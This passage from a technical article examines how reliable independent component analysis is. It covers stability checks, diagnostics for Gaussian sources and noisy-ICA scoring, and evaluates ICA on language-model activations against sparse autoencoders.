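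The earlier example of 1,000 samples with one Laplace source and two sources from a t distribution with 15 degrees of freedom would produce such a block. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the typical angle is at least 8 degrees for the two t sources, but may be as low as 1.8 degrees for each pair that includes the Laplace source. Since every refit starts at the original solution, the test measures sampling error without the effect of differences in starting point, but it can't detect whether the original solution was a poor local optimum.

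Hyvärinen's significance tests apply ICA separately to data from each session or subject and check whether components from different datasets are more similar than expected by chance. The null hypothesis is that, after whitening, the directions ICA finds in each dataset are random. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2, which gives a p-value for each pair of components. The user then corrects for the number of pairs compared.

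Two sessions in 20 dimensions give 400 pairs of directions to compare, and a simple correction at the 5% level requires a cosine of about 0.74 for a significant match. In 768 dimensions there are 590,000 pairs, but a cosine of 0.19 is enough, which means the two directions can be 79 degrees apart. Because a match in high dimensions can be significant but very inaccurate, the user should report the angle as well as the p-value.

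### Optimisation failure and lack of information

If different starts give different answers on the same data, the problem is in the search. The contrast has several peaks or flat stretches, and some runs stopped in the wrong place. The false solutions described earlier, in which two outputs are the sum and the difference of two sources, are easy to recognise because each output has a cosine of about 0.71 with the same two outputs of another run. Tichavský and colleagues found that how often these solutions occur depends on the number of sources, the length of the data and the stopping rule. The user can compare the contrast at the competing solutions and keep the best one. More restarts or a better starting point may also help.

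If runs from different starting points agree but different samples give different answers, the data contain too little information to determine the solution, and more restarts won't help. Agreement between starts is weak evidence that a solution is real. If two sources are both Gaussian, the measured kurtosis in a sample of 10,000 points still peaks at some angle, and every start may find that peak, but a new sample moves it to a random angle.

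It is better to run the two checks separately, because if each refit changes both the start and the sample, a low ICASSO score could come from either. Split-half comparisons also need to be adjusted for sample size. Each half has half the data, so its error variance is twice that of the full fit, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance of the full fit. A typical disagreement of 10 degrees between halves therefore corresponds to an error of about 5 degrees in the full fit. In high dimensions, the halves may be even less accurate than this scaling predicts, because they can have too few samples. For example, the d² guideline for 768 dimensions is about 590,000 samples, so a dataset of a million meets it but each half falls short.

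### Testing for too many Gaussian sources

Refitting shows that some components are unstable, but not whether the cause is having more than one Gaussian source. Economists often check for this by testing whether their model's residuals, which are the observed mixtures, look Gaussian. *Two Gaussians, Too Many* shows that this check fails because each mixture contains some of every source, so one strongly non-Gaussian source can make all the mixtures non-Gaussian, however many of the other sources are Gaussian.

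The paper simulates three variables with one source of excess kurtosis 15.5 and two Gaussian sources, so the mixing matrix is not identifiable. A joint normality test on the mixtures rejected normality in at least 99% of data sets. A stricter rule, which requires each of the three series to fail a normality test, missed the problem more often with more data, accepting 19% of the data sets with 150 samples and 53% with 500. When only one source was Gaussian and the matrix was identifiable, the same rule excluded 63% of the data sets with 150 samples.

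The proposed alternative is to examine how the estimated mixing matrix varies across bootstrap samples. If at most one source is Gaussian, the log-likelihood has a single peak, apart from the order and sign of the sources, and is close to a parabola around it. The bootstrap estimates are then approximately normally distributed around the fitted matrix. The paper proves this separately for exactly one Gaussian source, because the usual theory fails in that case.

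If two sources are Gaussian, rotating them together does not change the log-likelihood, so the fitted rotation angle φ can take almost any value from one bootstrap sample to the next. An entry in an affected column then varies roughly like r cos φ, where r is a constant. A cosine changes slowly near its extremes, so the values cluster near r and −r, which would explain why the simulated distributions have two peaks. With 500 samples, the bootstrap estimates of an entry whose true value was 0.55 averaged −0.07.

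The diagnostic is therefore a normality test on the bootstrap estimates. It must use only a few estimates at a time, because their distribution differs from a normal one by order 1/√n even when the matrix is identifiable, and a test on thousands would detect this harmless difference. One of the paper's rules uses n^(3/5)/3 estimates, or 14 when n is 500.

A single test of this size has little power. At 500 samples and the 5% level, it rejected identification in 17% of data sets with two Gaussian sources, and in 27% with 21 estimates. The paper's decision rule instead divides some of the bootstrap estimates into separate batches (17 batches of 14 for n = 500) and tests every matrix entry in each batch. It then checks whether each entry's p-values are uniformly distributed, as they should be under identification, and corrects for testing nine entries. The table shows how often this rule and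 the rule based on the mixtures flag a data set as unidentified.

| Sources besides the strongly non-Gaussian one | Mixture rule, n = 300 | n = 500 | Bootstrap rule, n = 300 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly non-Gaussian, one Gaussian | 39.9% | 20.4% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| One nearly Gaussian, one Gaussian | 72.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% | 76.3% |
| Two Gaussian | 61.5% | 46.1% | 64.1% | 77.9% |

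The bootstrap rule produces too many false alarms for a test at the 5% level. Larger samples reduce the false alarms and increase the power, but with 500 samples the rule still misses more than a fifth of the unidentified cases.

The middle row shows weak identification. The nearly Gaussian source has a kurtosis of 10/√n, which is 0.45 at 500 samples and shrinks as the sample grows. By the approximation for nearly Gaussian sources, the angle between this source and the Gaussian one has a standard deviation of at least 14 degrees at every sample size. The diagnostic therefore rejects almost as often as with two Gaussian sources. That is useful to someone who wants reliable confidence intervals, but they can't tell from a rejection whether one or both sources are exactly Gaussian.

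Applying the normality test to one column at a time shows which columns are poorly identified. In the weakly identified case with 500 samples, the tests rejected normality 5.8% of the time for the column of the strongly non-Gaussian source, and 46% and 42% of the time for the other two. Confidence interval coverage also differed between columns. With two Gaussian sources, nominal 90% bootstrap intervals covered the true entries in 82% to 84% of data sets for the first column, but only 39% to 78% for the others.

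The method assumes independent sources from the normal-inverse Gaussian family, which allows for heavy tails and skewness and includes the Gaussian as a limit. A rejection could also occur because these assumptions are wrong. In the simulations with one Gaussian source, the fitting program was given the information that one source was Gaussian. The theory suggests that users don't need to know this, but the error rates in the table don't test whether that is true. All the simulations have three variables. A 768-dimensional fit has 590,000 entries to correct for, and these results don't show how much power would remain.

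The paper applies the diagnostic to 780 months of US data on financial uncertainty, industrial production and macroeconomic uncertainty. It did not reject with batches of 10 to 28 estimates. The estimated sources looked strongly non-Gaussian, with excess kurtoses of 17, 26 and 11, but leaving out the twelve months of 2020 reduced the largest to 1.9. Much of that source's apparent non-Gaussianity comes from the pandemic, so the fit is worth repeating without that year.

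### Scoring competing solutions when the data are noisy

With noise, even the correct unmixing matrix gives dependent outputs, because the same noise enters several of them. An ordinary independence test would therefore penalise the correct matrix. *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues) defines a score that corrects for Gaussian noise of unknown covariance.

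Let F be a candidate unmixing matrix, y = Fx its outputs and C their covariance matrix. Without noise, the outputs are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function, E[exp(itᵀy)], equals the product of the individual ones, E[exp(itⱼyⱼ)], for every vector t. The score multiplies each side by a correction and takes the absolute difference:

Δ(t) = | E[exp(itᵀy)] · exp(−½tᵀdiag(C)t) − ∏ⱼ E[exp(itⱼyⱼ)] · exp(−½tᵀCt) |

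where diag(C) keeps only the diagonal of C. To see why the noise cancels, suppose F is correct. The outputs are then the sources plus Gaussian noise with some covariance Λ, and C = D + Λ, where D is diagonal. The noise contributes Λ to the exponent of the joint function and diag(Λ) to that of the product. After the corrections, both exponents contain Λ + diag(Λ) + D, and the two sides are equal. Kumar and colleagues prove that for non-Gaussian sources and an invertible F, the score is zero for every t only if F is correct up to order and scale.

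The user replaces the expectations with sample means and averages the score over random vectors t from a standard Gaussian. The score is hard to minimise directly, so Kumar and colleagues run several ICA algorithms and keep the solution with the lowest score. They tested this with five noisy sources that take the values 0 and 1, using 100,000 samples. The table gives the median Amari error, which is zero when the estimated mixing matrix is correct up to order and scale. PEGI uses kurtosis, CHF is the same iteration with the characteristic-function contrast described earlier, and PFICA is a slower method that minimises the score without the noise correction.

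| Method | κ₄ = 994 | κ₄ = 15 | κ₄ = 0.13 | κ₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGI | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.131 | 1.802 |
| CHF | 1.524 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| PFICA | 1.525 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| FastICA | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.070 | did not converge |
| Lowest corrected score | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Lowest uncorrected score | 1.52 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

PEGI fails at zero kurtosis and CHF fails for very rare sources, but choosing the solution by its noise-corrected score avoids both failures. The uncorrected score picks a bad solution for the rarest sources. Choosing by the corrected score is less reliable in small samples. In a test with six sources, several of them heavy-tailed, this method had an average error of 0.44 with 200 samples, compared with 0.39 for PFICA alone. With 10,000 samples its error was 0.084, lower than that of any single method.

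One can also use the score to choose between different starts of the same algorithm. For CHF with 10,000 samples, taking the best of 30 random starts reduced the mean error from 0.51 to 0.39 and its standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.34. An extension scores one direction at a time by checking whether the part of the data along the estimated columns is independent of the rest. In a nine-dimensional example, this score fell steadily as the direction approached a true column.

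A low score is meaningful only in comparison with other solutions. If the data are Gaussian, the two sides of the formula are equal for every F, so every solution scores zero. For the same reason, the score can't detect an arbitrary rotation among Gaussian sources. It also approaches zero as F shrinks towards zero, so the user must scale the outputs of all candidates to the same variance before comparing scores.

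Another difficulty is that the first correction factor shrinks rapidly as the dimension d grows. With unit-variance outputs, its average over the random vectors t is 2^(−d/2), which is about 0.0002 in 25 dimensions and 10^(−116) in 768. Shorter vectors t would keep the factor from becoming so small, but the sampling error would remain. The error bound that Kumar and colleagues prove grows at least as fast as d^1.5/√n, so small differences between high-dimensional solutions may be noise.

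### Reading a mixed result

Suppose FastICA with the kurtosis contrast finds ten components in 10,000 samples, and all ten recur from each of 50 random starts. The user then fits the two halves of the data separately. Eight components, each with a kurtosis of about 3, recur with cosines of about 0.99, but the other two, with kurtoses near 0.1, do not.

Since the starts agree, the search probably didn't cause the instability. The next check is the largest values of the two unstable components. A single output of 12 would add 12⁴/10,000, or 2.1, to the measured kurtosis. That is far above the Gaussian null of 0.25, so a component that depends on one extreme sample can pass the first check and still fail the split. The kurtoses of these two components are much too small for either to depend on such a sample.

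The user can then compare the planes that the two unstable components span in each half. If the planes nearly coincide but the components differ by 20 degrees within them, the data can separate the pair from the other eight sources but can't separate the two components from each other. The error law for nearly Gaussian sources predicts a difference of about this size. With κ₄ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the full fit, and the difference between halves has a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

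However, two exactly Gaussian sources could produce the same result. The fitted angle in each half would be random, and because a quarter turn only swaps the two components, the halves would differ by 22.5 degrees on average. One split cannot distinguish the two explanations. The other checks do little better, because the bootstrap diagnostic reacts to both and the independence score hardly changes when the pair rotates.

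The user can report the eight stable columns individually and the remaining two only as the plane they span. If the two sources have a true kurtosis of 0.1, about 110,000 samples would reduce the error in their angle to 3 degrees. If they are Gaussian, their estimated kurtoses will shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and the angle will remain arbitrary.

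## Assessing ICA on language-model activations

In *ICA Lens*, Sida Liu and Feijiang Han fitted ICA to three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. For each layer, Liu and Han recorded this vector at one million token positions chosen at random from 10,000 documents, then ran symmetric FastICA with the log cosh contrast. They also fitted ICA to the embedding layer, which stores one fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary.

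They reason that a useful direction should respond to only a few tokens and should therefore look less Gaussian than a random direction. They offer ICA as a low-compute first look at a model and don't claim that it finds the model's true features. That claim would require the activations to follow the ICA model at least approximately, and a million of them to be enough.

### Convergence at every sample size

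A few tokens have much longer activation vectors than the rest, which makes FastICA slow or unstable. Liu and Han therefore divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening, which they call row normalisation. They count a component as settled when an iteration changes it by less than 10⁻⁴. In the usual implementation, the change is one minus the absolute cosine between the old and new directions, so the threshold corresponds to a rotation of about 0.8 degrees. The standard rule accepts a layer only if every component has settled, but Liu and Han add a fallback that accepts it if 95% have. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

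| Activations | Raw, standard rule | Normalised, standard rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Row normalisation helped at most of the sample sizes, but at 100,000 activations it made no difference to the number of accepted layers. Under the standard rule, the normalised fits passed in nine layers with 1,000 activations but in only eight with a million. The fits with 1,000 activations also needed fewer iterations in total, 2,177 compared with 3,107.

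A thousand activations are too few to determine 768 directions. When the whitened activations are projected onto the direction of any single token, the result is about 28 at that token and has a standard deviation of 0.48 across the others. The excess kurtosis of this projection is about 590, regardless of what the model computes. FastICA probably converges quickly because such sharp peaks are easy to find. Its convergence isn't evidence that the sample is large enough, because it shows only that the search has stopped moving.

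*ICA Lens* uses "stable" to describe components that settled in a single run. None of its fitting diagnostics or evaluations compares directions across random starts or token samples, so the checks in the previous section still need to be done.

### Whether a million activations are enough

When a layer fails both rules, the procedure halves the number of components and tries again on the leading principal components. Many layers passed with one component per dimension, but Gemma 2 2B seems to have needed several halvings. With one component per dimension, its components would be indexed from 0 to 2,303. Among the 47 residual-stream components in a random sample that Liu and Han labelled, the highest index is 890, and outside layers 2, 5, 6 and 25 it is 575. This suggests that most of the sampled layers passed with 576 components or fewer, a quarter of the number of dimensions.

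General fast methods need about d² samples, where d is the number of fitted dimensions. The last column of the table below gives d²/n, the approximate excess kurtosis of the data along a direction that points at one typical token.

| Fit | Samples | Fitted dimensions | n/d² | Single-token artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, full | 1,000,000 | 768 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if full | 1,000,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
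| Gemma 2 2B, half | 1,000,000 | 1,152 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a quarter | 1,000,000 | 576 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, largest fits | 1,000,000 | at least 1,941 | at most 0.27 | at least 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, embeddings | 256,000 | 2,304 | 0.05 | 21 |

By this guideline, GPT-2 Small has enough data, but the largest Qwen fits do not. A full Gemma fit would have far too few samples, while a fit with 576 components has three times d² samples. The drawback of using fewer components is that PCA reduces the number of dimensions without reducing the number of features.

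Very high kurtosis can make up for a small sample. Among 50 randomly sampled components per model, the median excess kurtosis is 23.5 for GPT-2 Small, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. A source's own peak rises above the single-token artefacts once the sample size n exceeds about d²/κ₄. For a full Gemma fit at Gemma's median kurtosis, this threshold is about 310,000 samples, well below a million.

High kurtosis also makes sources easier to find. With the kurtosis contrast, the estimated direction's overlap with a source grows from one step to the next if the fourth power of that overlap exceeds about 15d/(κ₄²n). At the median kurtosis, the required starting overlap for GPT-2 Small is 0.07, and a random direction typically overlaps with the closest of 768 sources by 0.12. For a full Gemma fit, the required overlap is 0.10, but the typical one is only 0.07. For a Gemma fit with 576 dimensions,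 the required overlap is 0.07 and the typical one is 0.13. Gemma's smaller fits therefore also seem more trustworthy, though these figures are rough because Liu and Han use log cosh.

Liu and Han compared the kurtosis of three kinds of direction in every layer. Random directions, 32,768 per layer, were close to Gaussian. The dictionary directions of public SAEs were clearly non-Gaussian, and the ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian. ICA's lead over SAEs is expected, because FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and SAE training does not. Running FastICA on Gaussian data of the same size would give a fairer baseline than random directions, but the paper does not report this. The artefact column roughly indicates what this baseline would find, and most of the sampled components are far above it.

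### What readable labels show

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model to test whether people could interpret them. Expert annotators looked at the text on which each component responded most strongly, proposed a label, and tested it on sentences written for the purpose. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "After" scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 with "after" changed to "when". The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, while 8 remained unclear. A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

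The new sentences are good evidence against one kind of artefact, since a direction that merely points at one sampled token should not respond reliably to new text. They are less useful for embeddings, where each sample is a vocabulary entry and a direction that points at a single sample would automatically have a readable label, such as "kick".

If FastICA had rotated a "financial" direction and an "investment" direction by 30 degrees in the plane they span, both results would still respond to text about banks, and an annotator could label both with confidence. The labels would be useful, but they wouldn't show that the data uniquely determine these two directions among all those in the plane.

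Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) show in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features can be readable without being reproducible. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automatic explanations could still score highly at predicting when a feature is active, even though few features recurred when the SAE started from a different seed. Human annotators may be stricter than an automatic score, but *ICA Lens* has no such control, so it is unknown how many labels annotators would give to components from an untrained model or a random rotation.

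Components with low kurtosis are more likely to have low-confidence or unclear labels. Of the 150 components, 13 have an excess kurtosis below 4, and 10 of those have such labels, compared with only five of the other 137. In theory, this would be expected if FastICA cannot determine weakly non-Gaussian directions. A simpler explanation may be that a component with low kurtosis tends to respond moderately to many tokens, which makes it hard to describe even when the direction is right.

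### Components that depend on wider context

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component depends on. For each component, they took the roughly 20 examples with the strongest response, cut each text to its last one, two, three or more tokens, up to 11, and recorded the shortest length that kept the component among the 15 strongest with the same sign. They call the average of these lengths the effective receptive field. It is one token for the "After" component, which has an excess kurtosis of 298, and 5.2 tokens for a Gemma component for immigration policy, which has a kurtosis of 6.3. Across all components, the rank correlation between receptive field and kurtosis is between −0.41 and −0.50, depending on the model.

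ICA's guarantee may therefore be weakest for the components that interest researchers most, those that respond to topics and situations instead of single words. The drop in kurtosis is only a small part of the problem. For a source that is zero except on some fraction of tokens, where its values are Gaussian, the one-unit variance with the kurtosis contrast simplifies to

(2/3)(1 + 3/κ₄)² / n

This is 0.8/n for κ₄ = 30 and 1.7/n for κ₄ = 5, so the loss is modest, but it reaches 33/n for κ₄ = 0.5. Most of the contextual components in the sample are in the first range, and some have high kurtosis. For example, one that tracks repeated identifiers with rising numbers needs 9.2 tokens and has a kurtosis of 35.

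The larger problem is that a contextual component may have few independent examples. If the word "after" makes up one token in 500, a million positions contain about 2,000 instances of it, spread over many documents. A component for Turkish text could also be active at 2,000 positions, but these might come from only 20 documents. Estimating the component from a different set of documents could then change its direction considerably, even though the formula predicts a tiny error because it assumes independent samples.

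### Tokens from the same document

A million positions from 10,000 documents average 100 per document. For clustered samples like these, the effective sample size is n/(1 + 99ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two positions in the same document. This correlation is computed for the quantity FastICA averages, so it differs between components. With ρ = 0.01, the million positions are equivalent to about 500,000 independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 92,000, which reduces the effective sample size for GPT-2 Small from 1.7 to 0.16 times d².

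*ICA Lens* gives direct evidence that nearby tokens share components. In a sentence about a visit to the bank, one GPT-2 component became active at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The paper treats this as a strength, since the component follows a context instead of a single word. Statistically, however, these five tokens provide little more information than one. Taking fewer positions from each document and using more documents would reduce the problem with little extra effort.

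### Dependent features

ICA requires its sources to be independent, but features of language rarely are. Liu and Han listed the five strongest components on the word "bank" in its financial sense, and in one layer these included "Business", "Organization" and "Pay". Whitening forces the fitted components to be uncorrelated over the whole sample, but it doesn't make the underlying features uncorrelated.

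If two features have a correlation of 0.3, correct whitening puts their columns at an angle of about 107 degrees. FastICA's directions are perpendicular, so at least one of them is wrong by about 9 degrees or more. As with noise of unknown covariance, a larger sample doesn't remove this error.

Heavy tails can also arise because some tokens have larger activations than others. This shared scale gives every direction heavy tails, and the earlier example of Gaussian variables with a common volatility shows that such tails carry no information about the mixing matrix. Row normalisation removes a scale factor that multiplies the whole activation. The results for random directions also suggest that a shared scale is not the only source of the tails. If it were, every projection would have the same kurtosis, but in the language models random projections are nearly Gaussian, while the median ICA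 component has an excess kurtosis of about 20.

Mesters and Zwiernik show that the mixing matrix can be identifiable without full independence. For uncorrelated sources, it is enough that all mixed entries in one higher-order table of moments or cumulants are zero. For example, every average of sᵢsⱼsₖ may be zero except the averages of sⱼ³. A weaker pattern also works, where an entry may be non-zero only if each source appears in it an even number of times. This pattern allows the average of sᵢ²sⱼ² to reflect a shared variance, so sources may become more active together as long as their signs stay unpredictable. Data with only a common scale also fit this pattern, so the theorem needs a further condition to exclude them.

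Language features probably violate even the weaker pattern. If "Financial" and "Investment" tend to be active on the same tokens with the same sign, the average of their product is not zero, which breaks the starting assumption that the sources are uncorrelated. The result is more relevant to features that share a level of activity but are otherwise unrelated.

### More features than dimensions

ICA returns at most 768 directions in GPT-2 Small, and the model appears to use many more. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features and a different random seed. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was 0.7 or more. About 52% of features were stable, which is some 8,550 features, or 11 per dimension. Chance can't explain these matches, because the closest of 16,384 random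 directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.16. One-to-one matching gave almost the same set of stable features, so a few features that match many others can't explain the result either.

With 11 features per dimension, on average 9% of the variance in the best linear estimate of a feature comes from that feature. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. If their active values were Gaussian, such an estimate would have an excess kurtosis of about 5.5. ICA components in GPT-2 Small have a median excess kurtosis of 23.5, which suggests that ICA finds features that are rarer or stronger than average, and that each component still contains a good deal of other features.

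### Outlier activations

A few tokens with extreme activations can dominate any estimate that relies on fourth moments. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries of the residual stream are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The same entries are large at every position and in every text, and they are most extreme at the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token also receives 52% of all attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information between tokens.

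Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis across the entries of one activation, whereas ICA depends on kurtosis across tokens. Subtracting the mean removes an entry that is equally large at every token, but not the difference between the first token and the rest. If the sample includes first tokens, they make up roughly one position in 1,000, and a direction that separates them from all other tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000. ICA would find this direction easily and in every run. The direction would be a real property of the model, but it would reflect position rather than meaning.

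Row normalisation limits the damage by giving all activations the same length, but whitening can make the lengths unequal again. A token whose squared length after whitening is three times the average still produces a single-token artefact nine times the size given in the table above. For the largest Qwen fits, that would be an excess kurtosis of at least 34, which is higher than the median component's.

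Some non-Gaussian directions may also reflect the training method more than language. Kaul and colleagues trained similar GPT-2 models with different optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. The kurtosis across entries was 140 with the popular optimiser Adam and about 3, the Gaussian value, with plain gradient descent. They suspect the outlier entries are a by-product of Adam and represent nothing in the input.

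*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) suggests that residual connections contribute to heavy-tailed activations. Under simplifying assumptions, including independent entries, the paper proves that mixing d entries with a dense orthogonal matrix divides their excess kurtosis by about d. Adding the original vector back, as a residual connection does, preserves the excess kurtosis. In the paper's experiments, activations stayed nearly Gaussian in 24-layer models without residual connections but developed heavy tails in otherwise comparable models with them. An analyst can check for this effect by counting the ICA directions that each line up with a single entry of the residual stream, but *ICA Lens* does not report this count.

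### Slightly nonlinear mixtures

Activations may also be nonlinear functions of the features. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study x = As + h(s), where h is a small nonlinear disturbance. They prove that linear ICA can still approximately recover A and the sources, with an error that depends on the size of h. Some other identifiability theorems are not robust in this way, because they allow mixing functions so flexible that they can approximate a wrong solution as closely as one likes, and the data then can't distinguish it from the right one in practice.

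The result requires independent, non-Gaussian sources and knowledge of the exact distribution of x, so it doesn't cover the dependence and sampling problems above. It also requires each source's range of values to be connected, which excludes a feature that jumps from zero to a minimum strength. Row normalisation is itself a nonlinear disturbance. Compared with dividing every activation by the same number, it changes each one by as much as its length differs from the typical length. If lengths vary by 20%, the relative size of the disturbance is also 20%, which is not small.

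### How far ICA agrees with SAEs

Liu and Han matched every ICA component to the public SAE feature in the same layer with the most similar direction. Most matches were moderate. The table gives the lowest, median and highest cosine similarities among the 50 sampled components of each model.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
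| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The lowest values are about what chance would produce with a dictionary of tens of thousands of directions. The medians are far above chance but correspond to angles of about 64 degrees. Fewer than half of the components would count as matched under the cosine threshold of 0.7 that SAE researchers commonly use. In the three median examples, however, the nearest SAE feature was active on the token where the ICA component responded most strongly, so the two methods may be detecting the same pattern through different directions.

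A low overlap can't show which method is wrong, because SAEs don't fully agree with each other either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) counts the features that recur in all three SAEs trained with different seeds on the small model Pythia-70m. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the amount of data and compares each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. In the table, k is the number of features active at once.

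| Source | Model and type of SAE | What differs between runs | Features that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, k = 64 | Seed | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU with a sparsity penalty | Seed | 76–81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, TopK, k = 64 | Seed | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, TopK, k = 128 | Seed | 56% |
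| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, TopK, k = 256 | Seed | 3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 5 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 25 million tokens | 17% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 million tokens | 29% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies define a match differently, and a cosine of 0.7 allows directions to be 45 degrees apart. The figure for k = 256 is also a special case, since only 21% of those features were active often enough to study. Still, the type of SAE and its settings clearly matter a great deal. The ReLU version is more stable but explains less of the activations' variance, 83% to 86% compared with 89% for TopK.

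Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues used the same data in the same order for every seed. Their figures therefore measure how much the result depends on the starting point, and agreement on new text could be lower. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues comes closer to testing sampling error. Several of the matched features they list have the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs shared a starting point, yet most features did not match. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, although almost no features agreed. A good fit to the activations is therefore a poor guide to reproducibility, as convergence is for ICA.

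In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, more training reduced the share of features that almost never recur, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. These features occupy a lower-dimensional region that is similar in every run. In synthetic data with 20 true features in a single plane, the SAEs found the plane but recovered the individual features poorly, and only about a quarter recurred in another run. An ICA fit with several nearly Gaussian sources fails in the same way, and in both cases the remedy is to report the subspace instead of the directions.

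One structural advantage of ICA is that its scores are a fixed linear function of the activation, so two fits with the same unmixing matrix always give the same scores. SAE codes can differ even when the dictionaries match. Nelson and colleagues applied the same greedy sparse-coding algorithm to pairs of TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M. On average, only 35% of the features active in either code were active in both.

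### Whether ICA adds anything to SAEs

A sceptic can point out that ICA finds at most one direction per dimension, while SAEs learn tens of thousands, many of which recur. SAE directions are also non-Gaussian, and many ICA components have a related SAE feature. On this view, ICA is a coarser version of the SAEs researchers already have, and its uniqueness theorem gives little assurance when activations violate most of its assumptions.

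Liu and Han reply that a small set of directions is often what one needs. They tested how well a few features predict the topic of a text, and ICA was competitive with public SAEs and better than PCA. They also removed the features most associated with one topic and measured whether this degraded a classifier for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than SAEs when few or moderately many features were removed, but SAEs matched or outperformed it beyond that. They caution that this second test is sensitive to its settings. In Gemma, SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries predicted topics less well than ICA, so a small set of directions is not enough by itself.

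The other part of the reply is that ICA needs less data and computation. Training Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, took 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and, in total, more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. ICA used a million activations per layer. This comparison somewhat overstates ICA's advantage, because the results of Ghosh and colleagues show that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructs activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. Someone who wants only a quick look could train a small SAE instead.

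The benchmarks and compute figures don't show whether ICA's directions are more reproducible than those of SAEs, although a uniqueness theorem ought to help with reproducibility. A simple experiment on GPT-2 Small would be to collect two million activations, split them into two groups with half of the documents in each, fit ICA to each group from several random starts, and count the components that recur with a cosine of at least 0.7. Training SAEs on the same two groups would give the first direct comparison. The experiment would also show whether kurtosis predicts which ICA components recur. For SAEs, Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur, the opposite of what they had expected.
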